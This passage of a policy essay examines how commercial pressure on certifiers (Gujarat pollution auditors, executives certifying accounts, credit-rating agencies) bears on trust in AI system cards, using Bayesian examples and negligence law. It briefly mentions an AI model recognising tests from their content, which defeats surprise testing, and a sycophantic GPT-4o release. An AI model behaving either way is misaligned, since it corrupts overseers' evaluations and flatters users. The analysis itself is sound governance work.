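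### Pollution auditors who depended on the polluter

The clearest evidence on how payment affects certifiers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three visits a year and reports to the state's regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

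Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives. Their study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, and they chose about half at random for a reform lasting two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
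3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the study, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), yet 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors who invented readings presumably chose figures just below the limit because very low ones would attract more attention.

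Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut false compliance by about 80%. Plants then reduced pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. Some false reporting remained under the new rules, where 39% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

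The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which one had the most effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without an adequate fee they could not afford to do the work. The researchers also offer some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, but the rate was similar in both groups and the main result held when the researchers adjusted for it. The study covered one kind of audit in one state, and they caution against assuming the same effect elsewhere.

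Several parts of the reform would suit AI. Someone other than the developer could choose the outside evaluator, and a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. Changing only who pays would accomplish less, because even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. To do what the Gujarat fund did, a central fund would have to come with guaranteed access for evaluators. Illinois could use the same design for the annual independent audits it will require.

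The engineers in Gujarat could check a reading against a fixed limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An AI evaluator can repeat a test of how often a filter fails, but repeating a measurement cannot establish whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The researchers could also detect invented readings from the way hundreds of them clustered, but there are too few frontier AI releases to use that method.

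Plant operators knew when their auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. Surprise visits solved this problem, but surprise tests don't solve it for an AI model that recognises a test from its content.

Truthful reports also mattered because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. A more honest AI evaluation would probably change a developer's behaviour less if the worst penalty were a $1 million fine.

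### Executives who certify company accounts

Company audits have the same basic arrangement as the old system in Gujarat, since the company chooses and pays the auditor. After accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It left the company paying but made executives personally answerable for the accounts. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report, in which they state that:

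- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, and have recently evaluated them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud by the people who run them.

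An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the Act's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

The Act also put auditors under a new oversight body, which decides who may audit listed companies and investigates and fines auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

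No estimate of the effect of executive certification is as clean as the one from Gujarat. Congress imposed the requirement on all listed companies at about the same time, along with many other rules, so researchers have no similar group of companies without it to compare. The case for it rests mostly on how it works. If executives only had to certify what they knew, their safest course would be to avoid learning bad news. The third and fourth statements make that harder, because executives must also vouch for the system that reports such news to them.

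Because Anthropic is a listed company, its executives now have to certify its accounts, but not its system cards. A similar rule for AI releases could require the chief executive to certify that he or she had received the safety team's objections, that the company had told its outside evaluators about known failures, and that it had tested the version it released. In the GPT-4o launch, certifying the last two points would have required somebody to ask whether the tests had finished.

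A signed statement that the model is "safe" would be much harder to enforce. Accountants have long-established rules for what a company may count as revenue, and a court can use them to judge whether an executive's certificate was false. AI developers have no agreed measure of acceptable risk, so an executive could honestly sign a statement that means very little. Heavy penalties could also encourage lawyers to make the certificate vaguer. Certifying specific facts about the process would reduce both problems. Boeing's shareholders later took a different route to personal responsibility by suing its directors over safety.

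### Credit ratings after borrowers began to pay

A credit rating certifies how likely a borrower is to repay. American agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared bonds from the 1970s that both agencies had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

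Standard & Poor's ratings rose for the bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from being generous. The higher ratings could still have been justified if the agency had been too strict before or if paying clients gave it better information, although better information would not obviously produce that pattern. The comparison with Moody's helps to rule out changes that affected the whole bond market, but the evidence comes from one switch by one agency, which chose when to make it.

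Duflo and colleagues cite two newer studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans or bonds. The team that monitored the ratings afterwards was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

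Regulators have mostly kept the payment model of credit rating agencies unchanged. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement under which agencies would charge for their ratings upfront, and later federal legislation restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they rate. An agency paid in advance keeps its fee even if the rating is poor, but it can still hope to be hired again.

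That hope is the part most relevant to AI, because evaluators want developers to give them access again. Paying evaluators upfront would help only if they also had the right to publish bad results, which METR lacked when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Griffin and Tang's comparison would be easier to copy. A developer could ask the staff who monitor a model after launch to rate its risks on the same scale the release team used, then publish both ratings.

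Investors can eventually check whether highly rated bonds defaulted less often, because there are thousands of bonds and each either defaults or doesn't. Anthropic's assessment that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" has no comparable record, and other developers don't use the same scale. AI certifiers could therefore grow gradually more generous for years, as Standard & Poor's did, without anyone being able to measure the change.

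### The evidence side by side

| Field | Form of pressure | Measured effect | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Competition with Airbus, costs and schedules, on employees who certify for the regulator | 39% of Boeing's representatives who responded reported undue pressure; no estimate of its effect on safety | FAA approval of each representative, a ban on interference and wider disclosure; in 2024 a panel still saw room for retaliation |
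| Medicines | Target dates for the regulator's decision | Odds of a later safety withdrawal 5.5 times as high for approvals just before a deadline, as first published; the FDA disputed the data | More power after approval and a later start to the clock; effect on the deadline problem unclear |
| Pollution audits | The plant chooses and pays its auditor | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance | Random assignment, central pay, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses; false compliance fell by about 80% |
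| Company accounts | Pressure to report good results; the company chooses and pays its auditor | No clean estimate for executive certification | Personal certification by executives and oversight of auditors; the company still pays |
| Credit ratings | The borrower pays for its own rating | Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match Moody's after it began charging issuers | Upfront fees and limits on other services; the borrower usually still pays |

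## How much to trust a certificate issued under pressure

If certifiers grow more generous under pressure, anyone who reads a system card has to decide how far to believe it, whether or not somebody at the company behaved badly. Pressure changes how often a developer certifies unsafe models, and therefore how well a certificate separates them from safe ones. It is not in itself evidence that a model is dangerous, because the same model with the same safeguards is as dangerous in a quiet month as in the week of a rival's launch.

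### A worked example

All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that developers consider 1,000 models for release and that 100 of them (10%) are unsafe. A certifier free of pressure passes 95% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones. It therefore passes 855 safe models and 10 unsafe ones, and 10 out of 865 is 1.2%. Under pressure, the certifier passes 99% of the safe models and 60% of the unsafe ones:

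| Decision | Safe models | Unsafe models | Chance that such a model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, no pressure | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Passed, under pressure | 891 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Refused, no pressure | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| Refused, under pressure | 9 | 40 | 82% |

A reader who ignores the pressure underestimates the risk by more than a factor of five. The certificate is still useful evidence, because even when issued under pressure it lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 6.3%.

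Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. Before the decision, the odds that a model is safe are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate for safe models divided by the pass rate for unsafe ones. This ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, without pressure and 99/60, or 1.65, under pressure. The higher the ratio, the stronger a pass is as evidence that the model is safe.

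The result depends on the assumptions as follows:

| Assumption | Passed model unsafe, no pressure | Passed model unsafe, under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of candidates are unsafe | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 10% are unsafe (the example above) | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| 30% are unsafe | 4.3% | 20.6% |
| 10% are unsafe; milder pressure, with 97% of safe and 25% of unsafe models passed | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 10% are unsafe; the pressured certifier passes everything | 1.2% | 10% |

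In the first three rows, pressure multiplies the risk by roughly five, whatever share of the candidates is unsafe. Whether that increase matters depends on how high the risk was without pressure. For a reader who thinks the certifier was as likely to be under pressure as not, the risk in the main example is 3.9%.

Commercial pressure can still coincide with danger, because a more capable model may both earn more and do more harm, and a company in a hurry may spend less time on safety training. Evidence of greater capability or shortened safety training is a reason to raise the starting 10%, but a rival's launch date alone is not.

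### Why a refusal can tell more

In the example, a pressured certifier refuses a model only when the evidence against it is very bad, so its refusals are more convincing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general result that covers this case. Suppose a higher test score is always better evidence of safety. If a certifier lowers its pass mark, both a pass and a refusal become worse news about a model, because the scores in each group are now lower overall.

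That holds when pressure lowers the standard but doesn't affect the tests. When pressure makes the tests worse, a refusal can be weaker evidence that a model is unsafe. If the certifier still refuses 5% of safe models but now catches only 40% of unsafe ones, it refuses 45 safe models and 40 unsafe ones, and the chance that a refused model is unsafe falls from 67% to 47%. To interpret a refusal, an outsider therefore needs to know whether the developer cut the testing or lowered the standard. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra at least rules out the certifier in the last row of the table above, which passes everything.

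### Evidence a reader can check

Commercial pressure affects some statements in a system card more than others. Readers can check some of the evidence, such as published data, tests that anyone can repeat, and reports written by the outside evaluators themselves, but they have to take the company's word for the rest.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a chance r that the company would report a pass whatever its tests found. Nobody has to lie for this to happen. Staff might drop an awkward result, count doubtful answers as passes or test a version that differs from the final product. Otherwise the company reports the result faithfully. Readers then hear of a pass with probability r + (1 − r) × 0.95 if the model is safe, and r + (1 − r) × 0.10 if it is unsafe. The table also includes a much better test, which only 1% of unsafe models pass:

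| Chance of a reported pass regardless of the results (r) | Model unsafe after a reported pass, ordinary test | Model unsafe after a reported pass, much better test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (readers can repeat the test) | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 5.4% |

When readers can repeat the test, the better test cuts the remaining risk tenfold. It hardly helps when r, the chance that a failed test is reported as a pass, is 50%. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass can never exceed 1/r, so if r is 20%, the report can't multiply the odds of safety by more than five, however many trials the company ran. A developer in that position would gain more trust by letting outsiders rerun a sample of its tests than by adding trials.

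Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit that differ largely in how much the auditor takes on the company's word. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on the company's written statements. At the next, it repeats a sample of the company's internal tests to confirm that the company ran them as described. The two highest levels aim to detect deliberate deception but were not yet feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues suggest the higher levels for situations in which companies have strong incentives to cut corners, which matches the arithmetic above.

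A second opinion helps only if it is independent. If an independent outside evaluator as careful as the unpressured certifier also passes a model that a pressured developer has certified, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 6.3% to 0.7%. If the evaluator reuses the developer's tests and misses the same unsafe models, the chance stays above 6%. Control over the text also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control of the report. Readers should discount such a report less than a summary the developer could rewrite.

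The most important claims are often the hardest to check. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidential inversion" in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary machine-learning result because its code and test data are public, but developers often give only a summary score for a safety benchmark. When developers claim that outside experts found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons, they almost never publish the procedure or the reason for the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues rate the reproducibility of a typical conclusion about systemic risk as "near zero". Their ratings are judgements made in a paper that argues for a policy, but they fit the gaps in the certificates described earlier.

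Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that publishing some test material would help attackers. They would let independent reviewers see that material in confidence. If even that is impossible, the developer could still report the claim but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. They wrote this rule for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but it would also suit readers of system cards. Even an excellent secret weapons test doesn't help readers who have no way to learn how good it is.

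*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for presenting test results in a common format, warns that developers may offer complete documentation as proof of good testing, even though completeness doesn't show how rigorous the tests were.

Commercial pressure favours the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, so findings that make a release harder to defend, such as the low refusal rate that Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 as an agent, need little scepticism. The finding that the model falls short of CB-2 deserves more, because it favours release and relies on the company's own judgement. METR's summary, which Anthropic could edit, deserves a level of scepticism between the two. Admissions that a model is powerful are less convincing than admissions that its safeguards failed, because a model's power also helps to sell it.

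### Who chooses the tests

If a developer chose tests that its model was likely to pass, a reader may learn little from the results, even by repeating every published test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow analyse a prosecutor who must report an investigation in full but may choose how to investigate. The judge wants to reach the just verdict and starts with a 30% belief that the defendant is guilty. Suppose the investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge considers each of these 60 as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she has no reason to prefer acquittal. If she convicts them all, half of those convicted are innocent, even though neither she nor the prosecutor has made a false statement or a mistake in reasoning.

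Suppose customers will use a model if the chance that it is unsafe is below 5%. A developer does best with a test that all 900 safe models pass, along with 47 of the 100 unsafe ones. Customers then accept 947 of the 1,000 models, each with a risk just under 5%. A test that passed only ten unsafe models would protect customers better, but it would clear only 910 models. Unlike the customers in this example, real readers often don't know exactly how weak the test is, so they need to ask who picked the tests as well as whether the results are accurate.

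### When silence is bad news

Developers also choose which results to publish. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of apples to explain why hiding a bad result may not work. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, so any seller with apples does better by stating the number.

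Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything. By this logic, a reader should take a missing test result as a sign that the model did badly.

The argument depends on conditions that AI releases often don't meet. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, and Milgrom points out that buyers in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". For claims about catastrophic risk, California's ban on false statements roughly meets the condition that sellers don't lie, but readers can't verify that a company has reported everything. A missing result could mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it did well on the test and withheld the details to keep them from attackers.

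With the unpressured test from the worked example and the same 10% starting risk, silence can mean very different things:

| What the reader knows about the missing result | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The developer certainly ran the test and hides only bad results | 67% |
| There is an 80% chance that it ran the test, and it hides only bad results | 30% |
| There is a 20% chance that it ran the test, and it hides only bad results | 12% |
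| It certainly ran the test, but also keeps half of its good results secret for security reasons | 17% |

Readers can infer more from a missing test result when the developer promised that particular test or published its result for the previous model. A late or missing system card is worse news if the developer had already finished its tests. Silence is weaker evidence about a developer that never promised to publish. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework mentions sharing information with governments about models that reach critical capabilities, but does not commit the company to publishing evaluation reports when it deploys a model.

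Vague claims cause a different failure. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Patients can't check this, partly because nobody has defined "best", so a better doctor can't distinguish himself by saying it. "The risk is low" has the same problem when the developer gives no number or test for it. Careful and careless companies can both write it, so readers can infer little from whether a certificate includes it.

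Readers also have limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only a fixed number of facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Buyers then assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one he reported. If a launch post gives five scores, readers should expect the developer's other comparable scores to be no better than the lowest of the five.

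Real people are less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders disclosed favourable private information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback, because hidden results seldom come out. A company can therefore gain by withholding mediocre results as well as terrible ones. Readers should treat silence as bad news, though not always as the worst possible news.

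Grossman shows that when buyers can't verify quality, a guarantee can inform them as disclosure would. A carmaker that can't prove a car's quality can promise to pay if it breaks down, and that promise costs more if the car is bad. A developer could similarly promise to pay anyone who gets past its filters. This works for failures that people can observe and companies can afford to pay for, but it would not cover a catastrophe. Grossman's model also assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of failure, whereas the users of an AI model decide what to ask it.

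### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its author's motive?

Rejecting an argument because of who makes it is a mistake if the reader can check every step. For example, when a developer publishes its prompts, answers and scoring, its need for revenue is no reason to doubt the arithmetic.

A certificate is mostly testimony, so its strength as evidence depends partly on how reliable the issuer is. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, note that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments ignore the reliability of the source. In their Bayesian account, an argument's strength depends on how its content and the reliability of its source interact. In the table of reported passes above, for example, a better test added a great deal of evidence when r was zero and almost none when r was 50%.

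When a company profits from a certificate, readers should give the certificate less weight, but the profit doesn't prove it false. Readers should also discount a claim that a model is dangerous when it comes from a rival company, or from somebody suing the developer, who hasn't published evidence.

How much to discount a certificate issued under pressure also depends on how pressure affects certifiers. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to expect some effect when the company under inspection controls the inspector, although the size of the effect may be different in AI. Readers should not apply the discount twice. Once they know that the final tests were complete and that an outsider repeated them, the launch date adds little information. If they know that the developer skipped a test, they should trust the certificate less because of the gap, but not lower their trust again for the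 rivalry that probably caused it.

### If every developer is under pressure

Another objection is that every frontier developer needs revenue and has rivals, so a discount for pressure applies to all of them and can't help anyone choose between them. This is partly right. If two system cards offer the same mixture of evidence and their developers face similar pressure, the discount does not change which one deserves more trust. Outsiders also can't measure pressure precisely enough to rank companies by their revenue or debts.

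The discount still matters to anyone deciding whether to use a frontier model at all or whether to require outside checks. The difference between 1.2% and 6.3% may change what a hospital or regulator decides, even if it applies to every product on the market.

The discount also differs between developers under equal pressure, depending on whether others can check their evidence. Suppose two developers report passing the ordinary test. One lets outsiders repeat it, and the other offers only a report that had a 50% chance of being favourable regardless of the test result. The chance that the model is unsafe is 1.2% for the first and 5.9% for the second. Developers can reduce the discount by publishing evidence that others can check, so applying it encourages them to do so.

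### Questions for a reader with a system card

The order matters, because each answer affects how much work the next question needs.

1. What does the developer claim, about which version, which users and which risks? If the claim does not cover the reader's intended use, the certificate offers little help.
2. How dangerous could a model this capable plausibly be without any certificate? The reader can start from outside tests of its abilities and from what similar models have done.
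3. Which main conclusions could an outsider check? For each one, the reader should note whether it rests on data, a repeatable test, an evaluator's own report or the company's word. For chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) provides a reporting standard for comparison.
4. Who chose the tests and the pass marks, and did they choose them before seeing the results?
5. Which results are missing that the developer promised or published last time, and has it given a reason that would apply equally to good results?
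6. What signs of pressure are there in this release, such as a shortened test, an unfinished version or a loosened rule? These should lower trust mainly in the conclusions that rest on the company's word.
7. Would a risk several times higher change the reader's decision? If so, the reader needs evidence from someone the developer does not control before relying on the model.

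## When pressure counts as fault in the certifier

A reader can discount a certificate without blaming anyone for it. Blame depends on what the certifier knew and did before signing. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) explores this question through a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea full of emigrants. People have told him that it may not be seaworthy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe, but it sinks and he collects the insurance money.

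Clifford, an English mathematician, holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths despite his sincerity, because he reached his belief by stifling his doubts when he could have investigated them. Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He says this reduces the owner's guilt "not one jot", because an act is right or wrong when a person does it, and luck can't change that afterwards. The owner's belief is still unjustified, even though the ship in this version is safe.

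Clifford agrees that the shipowner had to have the ship inspected however sure he felt, but he doesn't think the owner could otherwise believe what he liked, because a person who already wants a particular answer can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. That is a good reason for AI developers to give the final tests to people who aren't responsible for the launch.

The best-known reply to Clifford is William James's *The Will to Believe*, as Bivona recounts in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*. James defended "our right to adopt a believing attitude in religious matters" without logical proof. He argued that evidence can't settle some questions, and that refusing to decide them is also a choice, with its own risks. A developer could adapt his argument by saying that nobody can prove a frontier model is safe, and that holding it back may delay useful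 research or leave the market to a less careful rival.

James's argument does not excuse the shipowner, who could have settled much of his doubt by paying for an inspection. A developer can likewise find out whether its tests have finished and whether they covered the final version. James was also defending people who risk their own lives, whereas the passengers bore most of the risk in Clifford's story. Clifford is less strict than his critics suggest about doubts that remain after such checks. He writes that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief. A developer may therefore sometimes release a model despite unresolved doubts, but its certificate should mention them.

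Outsiders can't know a certifier's thoughts the way Clifford knows his shipowner's, so they have to infer what happened from evidence that ranges from very weak to strong.

### A motive that every company has

Every developer can earn more by releasing a model sooner. Companies that test thoroughly have this motive too, so an outsider can infer almost nothing from it about whether a company tested thoroughly.

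American courts take a similar view in securities fraud cases, in which investors claim that a company deceived them. Under the main federal rule, investors must show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth, and their complaint must contain facts that strongly suggest this. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the US Supreme Court required the guilty explanation to be at least as convincing as any innocent one. Appeals courts have held that a wish to raise capital or support the share price is not enough to meet this standard, because nearly all executives share it. Some courts give more weight to personal gain, such as executives selling their own shares at a price inflated by a false statement.

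These rules now apply to Anthropic as a listed company. An investor who could prove only that the company released new models ten days before its listing would probably lose early in the case.

### A deadline set by a rival

A company that picks a launch date to get ahead of a competitor has picked it for a reason unrelated to the state of the tests. That motive is more informative than a general wish for revenue, because it identifies a specific release and the weeks in which testing might have suffered.

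A competitive deadline doesn't show that the safety tests suffered. Companies routinely plan launches around competitors, and a team that prepared its tests early can finish on time. Neither negligence law nor securities law makes a competitive deadline wrongful in itself. Lawyers mainly use the deadline to explain why a company did something else, such as cancelling a test.

### Tests cut to meet the date

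Suppose a company's internal plans allow four weeks for testing, and a manager cuts this to one week in a message that mentions the launch. This shows the company issued its certificate with less evidence than it had planned to collect, for a reason unrelated to safety. The shorter programme may still have been adequate, for example because automation had made the other weeks unnecessary or because the original plan repeated tests the company had already run.

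The legal question is whether the company took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that a person is careless to skip a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens.

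For an AI release, the useful comparison is between the cost of more testing and the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose another week of testing would cost a developer $20 million, mostly in lost sales. The model has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a $5 billion loss, and the extra week would find the flaw half the time. Waiting prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $50 million, so a careful developer would wait. If earlier tests had already reduced the chance of such a flaw to 0.2%, waiting would prevent only $5 million of expected loss, and launching would be reasonable. The break-even chance is 0.8%.

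A developer that skipped tests can't simply assume the lower probability, because it needed those tests to establish that probability. There is also a good argument that B should exclude most sales lost to rivals, since society loses little when a customer buys a similar product elsewhere.

Hand's formula is only a guide. Nobody knows the probability of a rare AI disaster, and juries usually hear a more general instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do. Hand's reasoning about haste is more useful. He thought it foreseeable that people would work carelessly in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, and treated this as a reason to keep someone aboard the barge. By the same reasoning, a rushed launch calls for more checking.

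A developer might reply that no rival tests for longer. Hand rejected a similar defence in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but he held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's answer that no standard requires its testers to specially train models for misuse tests is relevant to whether it was careful but doesn't settle that.

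Unlike Clifford, negligence law requires an injured person to show that the carelessness caused the injury, so if the ship arrives safely, no passenger has a claim.

### A warning that someone overrode

If a tester reports a specific danger and the person in charge launches anyway, the company can't claim that nobody thought of it, though it can still argue that the decision was honest. Staff raise many concerns before a release, most of which come to nothing, and a manager may have had good evidence against this one. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update despite expert testers' vague unease, which was poor judgement but less serious than ignoring a failed test.

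An outsider would want to know how specific the warning was, who received it and what they did next. A written reply suggests that someone weighed the concern if it addresses the warning, and that nobody did if it mentions only the launch date.

In California, ignoring a warning can expose a company to punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. The injured person must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil claim. Malice includes "despicable" conduct that shows a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A company pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct, approved it, or knew beforehand that the employee responsible was unfit and consciously disregarded the risk to others. A junior tester's worry would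 usually not be enough if it never reached one of these people.

The classic case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and there was evidence that managers had decided against inexpensive improvements. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld.

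Directors can also be liable for failing to hear warnings. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, and must not knowingly ignore those reports. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to report on food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed.

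Two years later another Delaware court allowed Boeing's shareholders to sue its directors over the 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and treated the first crash as a public-relations problem. The judge also relied on allegations that directors had made false public claims about how closely they monitored safety. At that early stage, judges in both cases had to assume that the allegations were true. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations against them were true.

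These decisions make it risky for an AI developer's board to have no formal way of hearing about safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gives its directors a good defense against a claim that they had none, but wouldn't protect them if it received serious warnings and knowingly did nothing.

### A false or incomplete statement afterwards

A written statement can be the strongest evidence of fault, because outsiders can compare it with the records. If a company writes in a system card that testers examined the final model, but the test logs end before that model existed, it has published something untrue. There are fewer innocent explanations for this than for a missing test. The writer may have relied on a colleague's mistake or used an ambiguous word such as "final" in a different sense.

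A false statement doesn't prove that the testing was poor. A company might test a model well and lie about the dates. Another might launch recklessly but honestly publish how little it had tested. That release could be negligent even though the certificate misled nobody.

Consumer protection law focuses on the statement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Since the 1970s it has required companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, and it expects more evidence when a false claim would do more harm.

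Under the reasonable-basis rule, a company can break the law by making a claim without adequate evidence, even if the claim later turns out to be true. This is the closest American law comes to Clifford's verdict that the shipowner is guilty even if his ship arrives safely. California's SB 53 bans only false or misleading statements, and it has a good-faith exception.

Many certificates begin with "we believe". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered such statements in the documents a company files when it sells shares. It held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By analogy, investors who read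 "we believe the safeguards are sufficient" would probably assume that the company had finished testing them. The company selling the shares is liable even for innocent mistakes in these documents, so investors don't have to prove a motive to deceive.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI contain allegations at every one of these levels. The best known is by the parents of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their lawyers set out the case in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. Its account of the rushed GPT-4o launch relies partly on press reports, and some allegations have much better support than others:

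| Kind of evidence | What the parents allege | Support and replies outside the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion within a year, and unnamed investors pressed for an early launch | Every developer has a motive to grow; the lawyers had not identified the investors |
| Deadline | Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google | Anonymous press sources; OpenAI denied that the date came from anything but safety and readiness |
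| Shorter tests | OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety work into one week | OpenAI confirmed one week and called it enough |
| Overridden warning | Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time | Fortune's sources described a request to Mira Murati, who refused it |
| Misleading results | Perfect scores on single questions hid weaker results in long conversations | OpenAI later published both sets of scores |

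The accounts differ on who refused the request, and this matters for punitive damages. If Murati refused it, the lawyers may still be able to show that a leader of the company knew, but they would have less evidence against Altman himself. Both accounts could also be true if they describe separate requests.

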